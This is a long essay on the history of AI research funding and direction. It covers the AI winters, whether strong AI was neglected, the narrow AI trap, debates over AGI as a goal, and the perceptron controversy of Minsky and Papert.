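Private investors also rushed into expert systems. The best advertisement was XCON, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold expert-system software and expensive computers built to run LISP.

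Some researchers expected trouble. At the 1984 AAAI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called this unlikely but said some people referred to it as the "AI Winter".

Much of this had happened by the end of the 1980s. DARPA dropped the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later turned towards high-performance numerical computing. Ordinary workstations, especially from Sun Microsystems, became good enough to ruin the market for LISP machines. Companies that had bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts needed new ones to maintain the systems. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989. The boom had also driven up the wages of AI specialists, so few other companies could afford to do the same.

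The market shrank, but in the late 1990s North American customers still spent about $250 million a year on expert systems, and more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use.

Government funding fell less suddenly. Federal spending was highest in 1988, the last year in the table, even though the expert-systems business was already in trouble. DARPA's support for basic AI research fell earlier, from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. The DARPA budget line that later included basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996, but it's an imperfect guide because it also covered subjects such as microelectronics. A separate applied programme in intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995.

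### One winter or two?

Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, experienced the first supposed AI winter first-hand. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) blames the Lighthill report for drastically reducing AI funding worldwide. If he is right, the number of people in AI should have stopped growing, or the main laboratories should have lost a lot of money.

Haigh argues that there was no such winter. He points to SIGART's rapid growth and to the increasing use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books throughout the 1970s. He thinks the big cuts, where they occurred, mainly hurt a few laboratories that ARPA had funded through informal agreements. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience came to be treated as the history of the whole field.

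American budgets mostly support Haigh, since even the three leading laboratories kept most of their DARPA money. The clearest loser was SRI, which had committed heavily to robotics. After Lighthill's criticism, the Defense Department set up its own panel to assess DARPA's AI work. The panel included some leading AI researchers but raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and DARPA moved money from robotics to research with military goals. But the computer scientist Saul Amarel maintained that Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States.

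Bundy and Haigh can both find support in this record because membership figures don't measure money. SIGART's new members included students and programmers who had no grants to lose. If funding had stayed constant while the number of researchers doubled, the average researcher would have had half as much. Because US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1969 and 1979, a laboratory with a constant dollar budget would also have lost about half its purchasing power, except on things like computers that were getting cheaper.

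Britain probably had an AI winter in the 1970s. In the United States, AI as a whole kept growing, but its leading laboratories faced stricter conditions and probably lost some funding in real terms. Describing both as one worldwide collapse exaggerates the influence of Lighthill's report, particularly because Congress had restricted military research more than three years before it appeared.

There is less disagreement about the late 1980s, which Haigh regards as the start of the real AI winter, lasting two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. The drop partly reflects the unpopularity of the name, since researchers continued related work under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. The slump wasn't universal, as funding for AI in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

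### How instability does damage

Unstable funding can slow research even when the total over several years is generous. Some projects take longer than a funder is willing to wait. DENDRAL, the expert system that inferred chemical structures, took almost ten years to develop, and MYCIN took eight. If a project has to show results every year, its leaders have good reason to choose problems they can solve before the next review.

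Frequent reviews also encourage researchers to give demonstrations, which can be misleading. A demonstration has to work only once, on examples its builder picked. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a 1971 program that conversed about toy blocks, became famous for one long, fluent dialogue. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even in its tiny world. Basic research into why such programs failed would perhaps have been more useful, though less impressive.

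When funding stops, teams also break up. Their papers and programs survive, but much of what a team knows about its mistakes and half-finished ideas is in its members' heads.

DARPA's research on speech recognition had all these problems. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to extend the funding for another five. He originally wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers.

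In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to these goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed in advance on how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. The agency ended it without funding the second five years. According to the National Research Council, Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives but lacked a conspicuously good device. Marvin Denicoff, of the Office of Naval Research, later got money for a study, based on visits to all the sites, of what the teams had achieved and where they had gone wrong. The study was probably needed only because the teams had broken up.

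DARPA did not resume large-scale funding for speech recognition until 1984, leaving a gap of about eight years. The private sector could be unreliable too. James and Janet Baker, speech researchers from Carnegie Mellon, left IBM in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which quit the speech business less than three years later. They then founded Dragon Systems and survived partly on government contracts.

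The gap probably delayed speech recognition by much less than eight years. IBM and other companies continued their own research and made important advances. Computers were also too slow at first to make the Bakers' methods practical. Dragon didn't start building its main product for continuous speech until late 1993, when the Bakers realised that desktop machines would soon be fast enough.

When DARPA came back, it agreed on tests with the researchers in advance and evaluated every system each year. This made funding decisions less arbitrary, and good methods spread quickly from one laboratory to another. But critics worried that everyone was adopting the same techniques and that basic research was suffering.

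### How much went to strong AI?

It's hard to say how much funding strong AI received, because researchers pursued it alongside other goals. It was probably best funded in the 1960s. ARPA gave Minsky and McCarthy money with few specific objectives, so they could spend it on general intelligence if they liked. Part of Project MAC's $770,000 a year supported such work, and some paid for tools and work on narrower problems.

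The later changes hurt strong AI in ways that the totals don't show. Lighthill approved of practical automation and recommended closer ties with industry, so his criticism was mainly of general-purpose research. The Mansfield Amendment likewise favoured projects with an obvious military use. Federal spending grew rapidly in the 1980s, but much of the increase went to applications. The $86 million for basic AI research in 1988 is at best an upper limit on federal spending on strong AI, since it also covered work on speech, vision and other specific abilities.

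Cyc, which began in 1983, was the decade's most ambitious project and had more general aims. Doug Lenat wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from an industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

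That figure seems too high for Cyc alone. Spread over the 11 years before the project became a separate company, it comes to about $45 million a year, which is more than DARPA spent on basic AI research in any year from 1984 to 1988. A staff of 400 would also have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years. Perhaps the numbers are for the whole consortium, which had other projects. In any case, Cyc was a large and long-lasting investment in a general approach, and it didn't produce the self-educating system Lenat had hoped for.

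In 2009 Ben Goertzel, who later led two of the best-known AGI projects, claimed that about $3 million a year would probably be enough to achieve AGI within ten years. If he was right, poor funding was a serious obstacle that about $30 million in total would have removed.

Later events make this very doubtful. The ten years ended in 2019 without AGI. Nobody ran the exact experiment Goertzel proposed, but his own SingularityNET provides a partial test. It raised a reported $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017, more than he had asked for over the decade, and has not produced a system that people generally accept as AGI. However, the money came eight years later than he wanted, and some of it had to pay for an online marketplace for AI services.

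Older projects also count against the claim. MIT's AI researchers received about $5 million a year in 2009 dollars from Project MAC alone. They had far worse computers than Goertzel, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that small, well-funded teams with general aims had existed before. The systems with the best claim to general ability in 2026 came from companies that spent vastly more. Sam Altman said that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost over $100 million, and few people regard that model as AGI.

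A funder in 2009 had no good reason to believe that Goertzel's design would succeed for $30 million, since similarly confident predictions had failed for fifty years. Goertzel might argue that these companies took an expensive route and that a cheaper design would still work, which remains possible because nobody can rule out an untried design.

### Private money since 2010

DeepMind and OpenAI changed how much money an organisation openly aiming at AGI could expect to raise. DeepMind started in London in 2010 with a few million pounds from private investors, including Peter Thiel. Its early budget was similar to the one Goertzel had proposed. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which gave it access to Google's money and computers.

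OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. It later disclosed that it had received only about $130 million in donations. This was more than four times what Goertzel had asked for, but OpenAI decided it needed far more for computing power and staff. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

As of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital projects, mostly data centres and their equipment. Much of this capacity runs products for customers, so not all of the spending should be counted as spending on strong AI. But if only 1% of $300 billion went to research on more general systems, that would still be $3 billion, a thousand times Goertzel's annual figure.

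At least one approach to strong AI, training large neural networks, now attracts funding, so the old complaint that nobody will pay for strong AI is out of date for it. Early failures to fund this approach might have mattered a great deal, but a shortage of money no longer plausibly explains slow progress at the biggest companies.

### Who is still short of money?

Universities can't afford computers on this scale. A professor who wants to study how a very large model learns may have to join a company or ask one for access. Smaller experiments cost much less and may be enough for some important ideas, but their results don't always hold for large models.

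Supporters of other approaches, such as the cognitive architectures that Voss and Jovanović favour, are also poorly funded. Investors can reasonably answer that neural networks have produced better results, but funders in the 1970s could have made the same objection to the statistical methods that eventually succeeded in speech recognition. Those methods came largely from outside mainstream AI, and the National Research Council concludes that nobody could have predicted their success and that competing approaches are worth supporting. That justifies modest grants for several alternatives, although it doesn't establish which ones a funder should choose.

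Today's funding could also prove unstable. Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so vulnerable when officials in Washington changed their minds. A few laboratories did most of the early work, the researchers needed expensive computers, and for decades they produced nothing with clear commercial potential. The first two reasons still apply, and computers are now a much bigger expense. The third no longer applies, because millions of people and businesses pay for AI products. Companies can use that revenue to continue some research if investors lose interest, an option most AI laboratories didn't have in the 1970s.

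However, the leading laboratories' sources of money are closely connected. Google owns DeepMind, Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major backer of OpenAI. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. If AI products earned less than expected, several of these firms might cut spending at the same time, much as the markets for expert systems and LISP machines fell together in the 1980s. Research that may not pay off for ten years would probably be among the first things cut, since a company under pressure has to support the products its customers already use.

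## Why did most researchers stop aiming at strong AI?

Funders seldom paid for general intelligence as a goal in itself, but by the 1980s most researchers had also stopped proposing it. They had a good technical reason, since general methods had worked badly and specialised programs had begun to work well. Professional pressure probably also discouraged them, although most of the evidence for it comes from people who wanted more work on strong AI. This shift may also have done less harm than those people feared, since two of three advances behind today's most general systems came from work on narrow tasks.

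### From general problem solvers to performance programs

According to the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson in *Eye on the Prize* (1995), AI researchers at first aimed mainly to write programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. They later shifted their emphasis to what he called performance programs, which are highly competent but only in one area.

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, shows what the original goal meant in practice. A user described the starting situation, the desired result and the permitted actions. The program looked for a difference between the situation and the result, and then for an action that would reduce it. If it couldn't take that action yet, making the action possible became a new goal. Someone travelling from Leeds to Lisbon might reason the same way. A plane would cover most of the distance, but planes leave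 from airports, so the traveller must first get to one.

In principle, this procedure could handle any problem described in the right form. But people had to write the description, and the program had no other information about the subject, so large problems led to the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill criticised. The program solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but did little useful work.

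Expert systems such as DENDRAL and MYCIN largely avoided it by relying on specialists' knowledge. A researcher in 1975 who wanted a program that worked therefore had a strong reason to choose a narrow subject, regardless of what colleagues thought of strong AI.

Researchers retreated further from strong AI during the slump of the late 1980s. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that they made fewer bold predictions and did more "weak AI", meaning programs that help people rather than replace them. Companies and government agencies wanted better databases, graphics and word processors, and AI researchers settled for adding bits of intelligence to such products. Even so, Nilsson credits basic researchers of the 1980s with powerful new tools that were mathematically deeper than the old ones and drew more on statistics.

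In 1995 he thought the field was about to return to general programs, which would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. He was at least 13 years too early. In a lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) told Stanford students that little work was being done towards human-level AI and asked why. His prediction about tools has held up better, since language models now routinely use calculators, search engines and proof checkers.

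The lecture also included a joke chart of AI's progress, in which machines matched younger people over time. They matched a 40-year-old diagnostician in about 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, but the date for matching a 10-year-old child was a pair of question marks. The abilities that every child has were proving harder to program than those of a medical specialist, which was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to reach strong AI by collecting specialised skills.

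### Measuring progress by jobs

In 2005 Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI, and so towards fulfilling Simon's old forecast about "any work that a man can do".

For the lecture he took examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The examples included proofreader, roofer's helper, small engine repairer, geographer, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. If machines could do 300 of 1,500 jobs, the score would be 20%. Counting workers instead could make the score much higher or lower, since there are far more retail salespeople than geographers. Nilsson's wording suggests counting jobs, which makes sense for a measure of how varied a machine's abilities are.

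A company could score 100% on the test by building 1,500 separate programs, each for one job, without building anything that had general intelligence. In 1996, Nilsson had proposed a challenge without this loophole. He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory. The people in the building could give it any task that its sensors and limbs made reasonable, including tasks its programmers had never thought of. The robot would have to plan and learn for itself.

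Another difficulty is that a job combines many abilities, and machines are much better at some than at others. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, contrasts computers' large, reliable memories with their weaknesses in vision, manipulation and common sense. He wrote before ChatGPT, and language models have since improved a great deal at common sense. But the unevenness matters for any test based on whole jobs, because a machine that did nine-tenths of a paralegal's work and failed at the rest would get no credit for that job. The score could therefore stay near zero through years of real progress.

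The employment test was therefore more useful for describing the final goal than for deciding what to work on next. Nilsson favoured working in stages and liked a list of intermediate goals from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. A laboratory could work on any of these separately, so even a researcher with no interest in strong AI could contribute to it.

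### Was strong AI disreputable?

Nilsson's most serious charge is that concern for respectability had a "stultifying effect" on some researchers. AI had been criticised for its showiness, and now that they had made solid progress, they did not want to risk their standing. He thought this caution was one reason for the move from strong to weak AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the charge in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Ciro Santilli reproduces on a personal website. Bostrom adds that several of the field's founders, including Minsky and McCarthy, had expressed similar feelings.

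Other accounts fit this charge. In 2005 the journalist John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared being seen as dreamers. Ben Goertzel has described colleagues who hid their interest in AGI before the first AGI workshop in 2006. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the Chicago computer scientist David McAllester wrote that most academics in his field dismissed any talk of real success in AI.

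Researchers who avoided the name "artificial intelligence" had not necessarily given up on strong AI, since a new name could have made it easier to get a grant during the slump. McAllester, by contrast, describes disbelief, which need not involve stigma. If most academics sincerely thought that strong AI was centuries away, they had good reason to work on something else. McAllester thought that nobody could predict the date, and he recalled McCarthy's estimate of between five and five hundred years.

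Goertzel's account is stronger evidence because it describes people whose private interests differed from their public ones, as one would expect if they feared for their reputations. But he was trying to recruit people to AGI research, and researchers who shared his interest were more likely to confide in him, so his account can show that some people hid their interest but not how common this was.

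Nilsson says in *The Future of Work* that he had concentrated on strong AI himself, so he was complaining about the neglect of his own subject. He had also worked on Shakey, the mobile robot at SRI, where DARPA withdrew support for robotics in the 1970s. He knew the field as well as anyone, and his involvement doesn't make him wrong, but people whose favourite subject has become unpopular often mistake their colleagues' ordinary scientific doubts for timidity.

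Textbooks provide more independent evidence. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) classified 996 references to AI in leading AI textbooks. The most common expectation of AI was machines that behave like humans, yet 987 of the 996 references concerned putting ideal mathematical behaviour into computers. This supports the claim that researchers' work had moved away from the popular idea of AI. It doesn't show why, and mathematical work need not be narrow. An extremely general theory of how any agent should choose its actions would also count as ideal mathematical behaviour.

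The later history of the AGI community is a weak test of whether fear of ridicule was the main thing keeping researchers away. If it was, a conference and a journal of their own should have brought many of them into the open. Both existed by 2009, but the number of people in declared AGI projects was still small in 2020. Perhaps the stigma persisted among the committees that decided on jobs and grants, which would have given little weight to a specialist journal. It's also possible that few researchers had been hiding an interest in strong AI. A confidential survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking researchers what they would work on if nobody else's opinion mattered, and comparing the answers with their grant proposals.

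Stigma probably discouraged some people, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that it was the main cause of the retreat from strong AI, particularly because specialised programs had become more successful before the worst of the disappointment in the late 1980s.

### The narrow AI trap

Researchers can also drift away from strong AI without being embarrassed by it. Voss and Jovanović describe a "narrow AI trap" that could catch even a well-funded team that has a good theory and sincerely wants to build AGI. Under pressure to show quick results, the team's members use their own intelligence to solve a particular problem instead of building a system that can solve it.

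Two imaginary teams enter a competition to identify birds from their songs. One team studies birdsong and writes special rules for dealing with trills and background noise, which raises its score from 70% to 80%. The other builds a program that can learn to recognise many kinds of sound, including speech, engines and heartbeats, and it scores 65% on birds. Most people interested in general intelligence would prefer the second program, but the first team wins because the competition scores only bird identification.

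The winners can publish the best result so far, and other researchers try to improve on it, probably by adding more rules for birdsong. The second team has trouble publishing and may find it harder to get another grant. If it adds special rules of its own, its score will rise at once, whereas a better general learning method might take years and still lose. The field can therefore end up working on birdsong instead of general learning, even if every researcher chooses sensibly and nobody dislikes strong AI.

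Voss and Jovanović add that most people try to beat existing benchmarks and few try to change them. They also expect early AGI systems to do very badly on narrow benchmarks, IQ tests and professional entrance exams.

If that last point is true, funders have a problem, because a promising general system and a useless one would both get low scores. If the developers reject every existing test, funders have only their word that they are making progress, and repeated overconfident forecasts had made such assurances less convincing. Benchmarks became popular partly because they let outsiders check claims, as in DARPA's later work on speech recognition.

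A test that covers many tasks would give the second team in the example more credit. But it's hard to make one that people can't beat with a collection of special tricks, and some benchmarks that are called general are mostly collections of narrow ones. Designers of puzzles such as ARC-AGI try to avoid this by using tasks the system hasn't seen before. Even so, high scores bring money and publicity, so developers have a reason to prepare specifically for that sort of puzzle.

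### Is AGI a bad goal?

Some researchers think the field was right to avoid general intelligence as a goal, or would be right to do so now. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, agree with much of the complaint about benchmarks. They say people keep chasing top scores because doing so brings reputation and money, even though the scores poorly predict how well a system will work in use. But they think aiming at AGI makes this problem and several others worse.

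Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly argue that people who say they are pursuing AGI are often pursuing different things. In 2018, OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed in their contract to define it as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one definition and not the other. If a system did most human work but cost almost nothing to copy, it might earn little profit because competitors would drive down the price. A very good system for selling advertisements might earn $100 billion and be unable to do anything else.

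"General" is no clearer. It can mean that a system does many tasks, can learn any task, copes with unfamiliar data or accepts many types of input. A system may improve in one of these ways and get worse in another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this vagueness leads to bad science, because imprecise claims are very hard to refute. Researchers can run an experiment without a clear hypothesis and then present any result as a step towards AGI.

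Choosing a definition of intelligence also means deciding which abilities matter, and a definition based on economic value leaves out much that people care about. Because AGI projects now need enormous computers, a few rich companies make these decisions, often without much input from other disciplines or from the people the systems will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals by many methods, and that more kinds of people help choose them.

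They admit that they can't rule out a better definition of AGI that avoids these problems, but they still prefer to drop the goal. They think its main attraction is that it offers the whole field a single unifying vision, and they don't think the field should have one.

This is a good argument against letting AGI dominate the field, but it does much less to justify the field's neglect of AGI in the 1990s. If researchers should pursue many goals, at least a few should have been working on general intelligence when hardly anyone was. One of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' own examples shows how a field can go wrong without fixating on AGI. They point out that deep learning was neglected for decades while the AI industry put its money into expert systems, which had narrow, practical goals.

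Nilsson also discusses an older objection from the researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, who rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that the human level was in some ways too modest a target, since programs already did some things better than people. They also pointed out that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would want working models of the mind. Current corporate spending on AI suggests that the economic part of his reply has held up well.

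He was less convincing about vagueness. He compared AI research to a search for a goal "that we'll recognize when we achieve it", but the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI suggests that researchers may reach the goal, or come close, and still disagree about whether they have. Even a vague goal can be useful if people turn it into projects with results they can check.

### Where three advances came from

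Critics of AGI as a goal can also argue that researchers don't need to aim at it, because work on narrow problems will produce general systems anyway. Three advances that led to today's language models provide a rough test of this argument. Voss and Jovanović place all three in the wave of neural-network research that began in about 2012.

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was built for the narrow immediate goal of classifying photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Each program could make five guesses per picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

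This result fits poorly with the theory of the narrow AI trap. Most of the other leading entries relied on hand-designed visual features, such as descriptions of edges and textures. AlexNet learned its features from the pictures, so the competition rewarded the more general method. The large number of categories probably helped, since it's much harder to write good rules for a thousand kinds of object than for ten.

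The competition's narrow benchmark brought neural networks public success, but it doesn't explain why anyone was still working on them in 2012. Hinton had studied them for decades, largely because he wanted to know how the brain learns. That broader scientific curiosity kept the work going, even though neural networks won few competitions for much of that time.

The transformer also began with a narrow task. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced this type of neural network and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Earlier translation networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time. In training, a transformer can process all the words at once, and it learns how much each word should influence the interpretation of the others. The researchers also tried it on English grammar and hoped to extend it to images, audio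 and video. But a better translation system was a useful product, so people could fund work on one without believing in AGI.

The GPT series is different, because OpenAI had openly aimed at AGI since its founding. The first GPT, in 2018, was a transformer that learned to predict the next word in a large collection of books. OpenAI then gave it extra training for each of 12 language tasks, and it beat the best previous results on nine of them. GPT-2, in 2019, attempted tasks without this extra training. By 2020, GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the user's request. Each version needed less human work for each task, and a single narrow benchmark would tend not to measure that kind of progress.

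OpenAI still depended heavily on other people's narrow work. It took the transformer from translation research, and predicting the next word had been a standard part of speech recognition for decades. Only four months after the first GPT, Google released BERT, another transformer that learned from large amounts of text before being adapted to particular tasks. Somebody would probably have built something like GPT-3 within a few years even if OpenAI had never existed.

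OpenAI also could not tell from the goal of AGI which project to choose. In the same period it trained programs to play the video game *Dota 2* and taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, which could also be seen as steps towards general intelligence. The goal probably helped more by making the company willing to keep enlarging its language models before they had an obvious commercial use. A company that wanted only a better translator would have had less reason to do so.

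Two of the three advances therefore came from narrow goals, and the third came from a laboratory that combined a general goal with the products of narrow research. All three are successes chosen with hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how many good general ideas nobody tried. This selection also leaves out the many narrow projects that contributed nothing to general intelligence. For example, XCON saved its owner a lot of money, but no modern system descends from its rules for configuring computers.

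Voss and Jovanović would object that the test assumes what it needs to prove, because they don't think generative AI is a step towards AGI at all. If they are right, these three advances are weak evidence about the best way to reach it. But they still expect language models to be extremely valuable for training a real AGI, by supplying the massive amount of general knowledge it would need. So even on their view, people who were trying to translate German and label photographs have done some of the work needed to build AGI.

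## Did disagreement over methods hold the field back?

AI researchers have argued about methods since the 1950s, splitting into camps that learned little from one another, but the best-documented loss came from too much agreement. By the 1980s the leading American laboratories had settled on symbolic AI, and textbooks had dropped neural networks. A minority kept developing neural networks elsewhere, and they now dominate the field. Some researchers worry that the field is now neglecting alternatives to neural networks in the same way, although results since 2025 have weakened their case.

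### A field without a paradigm

The argument that disagreement slowed AI comes from Thomas Kuhn's work on the history of science. Kuhn noticed that most scientists spend their time extending an accepted theory to new cases, which he called normal science. This work is cumulative because once somebody solves a problem, everyone else can move on. It depends on a paradigm, a body of shared knowledge and assumptions that lets researchers agree on which questions matter and what counts as an answer.

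Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, argues that AI researchers were free to set their own questions because none of the many definitions of intelligence won wide acceptance. He thinks they started with a favourite method and then looked for questions it could answer. He also contrasts the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, with textbooks in mature sciences, where later chapters build on earlier ones. A student who wants to work on language or robots has no special need for Russell and Norvig's early chapters on game-playing.

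Computer chess was an exception. Any idea that made a program win more games was a contribution, and anyone could check it by playing. Alex Bernstein of IBM wrote the first program to play a full game in 1958, and regular tournaments began in 1970. In 1984 a panel of experts couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Deep Blue did so in 1997. Burfoot credits this progress to the clear goal and the objective test. He is probably right, but they mainly produced better chess programs.

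Research on planning is a harder case for the theory. STRIPS, a formal language developed at SRI, describes a situation as a list of facts, such as "truck A is in Miami". Each action has conditions that must hold before it, facts it adds and facts it deletes. Driving truck A from Miami to Houston requires the truck to be in Miami, deletes that fact and adds the fact that the truck is in Houston. A planner must find a series of actions that leads to the desired facts. Since people can describe a huge range of problems this way, a program that solved them all would be extremely useful.

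Researchers worked on STRIPS planning for decades and compared their programs on shared benchmarks, such as delivering packages cheaply and directing airport traffic. Burfoot thinks they got little closer to a general planner. Part of the reason is that the basic problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. If the facts can include numbers, such as litres of fuel, no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

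New planners did get better scores, but Burfoot suspects that their designers exploited peculiarities of the benchmarks. In a simple delivery problem, for example, a truck that goes to the wrong city can always drive back, so a planner can commit to a promising move without checking whether it leads to a dead end. This shortcut would raise the planner's benchmark score without making it better at planning in general, because it could strand a truck that had only one tank of fuel.

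Burfoot gives no measurements to support this suspicion. If he is right, though, the planning researchers shared a language, problems and tests, and their combined results still fell short of what they wanted. That would mean agreement isn't enough for progress, and that a bad test can make a stalled field look as though it's advancing.

Burfoot himself proposed that researchers compete at compressing large databases. A program compresses text by giving the shortest codes to the most likely words, so it has to predict text well to compress it well. He predicted that a small community on the margins of linguistics, working only on compressing English, would end up with a model that parsed and translated far better than the specialists' own programs.

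This was a good prediction for 2011. Large language models learn by predicting the next word, and they have overtaken specialised systems at many language tasks. But Burfoot expected researchers to work out the regularities of English themselves, including its grammar, and to keep their models small. Instead, language models have billions of parameters and learn grammar during training.

The right measure was also probably not the only thing the field had been missing. Speech researchers had long had a good test, which was how well their models predicted text, but they still didn't build on one another's results. One of them, Joshua Goodman, was so discouraged by the results that he headed a section of his review "Abandon hope, ye who enter here". He complained that people compared new models only with a simple standard one, which predicts each word from the previous two, and not with each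 other's work.

### The perceptron

The dispute over perceptrons is the most famous case of AI researchers rejecting a method. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, showed reporters a simulated perceptron in Washington on 7 July 1958. The program ran on an IBM computer in another building, according to Neuron Makers' *Genesis*, an online history. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

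The Mark I Perceptron, which Rosenblatt then built, was much more modest. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it as a 400-pixel camera connected through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. For each output, a perceptron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, it adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure would eventually find weights that classified all the examples correctly, if such weights existed.

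For some simple patterns, no such weights exist. Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert worked out many of these limits in their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*. The standard example is exclusive-or. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four possible inputs then require:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition on the weights |
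| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 and 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last row, so no weights can work, however long the machine trains. IISc's *The Perceptron* shows the same result geometrically. If the four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square, no straight line can separate the two yes corners from the two no corners.

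The proof assumes that the output unit adds up the inputs themselves. In a network with a hidden layer, it adds up the outputs of other units instead. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5. Its total is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the three units compute exclusive-or.

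Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons that first pass the picture through fixed detectors, each connected to only some of its points. They proved that these perceptrons can't tell whether a picture has an odd number of black points unless at least one detector is connected to every point, so adding more small detectors doesn't help. Exclusive-or is the two-point version of this problem.

Minsky and Papert had no proof that the limits they had found in single-layer perceptrons also applied to networks with several trainable layers. They wrote that the extension to these networks would probably be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgement and said it was important to confirm or reject it.

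Rosenblatt already knew about such networks. Lecture slides from Data C182, a university course on neural networks, list his publications on multilayer perceptrons from 1958 and 1962. But he lacked a good way to train them. When a single-layer perceptron makes a mistake, its inputs show which weights to change. In a deeper network, any of the hidden units could have caused the error, and his rule gave no way to identify which.

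### Did the book end the research?

IISc repeats the usual story that the critique in Minsky and Papert's book halted neural network research for a long time and ended its funding. Papert parodied this story in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants Lord DARPA's money for herself, so she sends Minsky and Papert, cast as the huntsman from *Snow White*, to kill the natural one. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* attributes the halt to a combination of causes, including government funding cuts.

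The most detailed study is by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, dates the defeat of neural networks to the late 1960s and the reopening of the debate to the late 1980s. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, discusses the defeat of three groups separately: Rosenblatt's, one at SRI, and one at Stanford led by the engineer Bernard Widrow.

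Two of these groups had changed direction before the book appeared. Widrow's group moved to adaptive filters, which clean up electrical signals, in the mid-1960s, and SRI began work on its robot Shakey in 1966. The published book can't have caused a decline that was already under way. Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to it, because Minsky had criticised perceptrons since the early 1960s and the two had shared some of their results before 1969.

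Olazaran argues in a 1996 article that the rise of symbolic AI led people to read the book as proof that the whole approach had to be abandoned. Supporters of symbolic AI increasingly controlled money and positions, and the broadest reading of the book suited them. Researchers closer to the subject interpreted the results in other ways.

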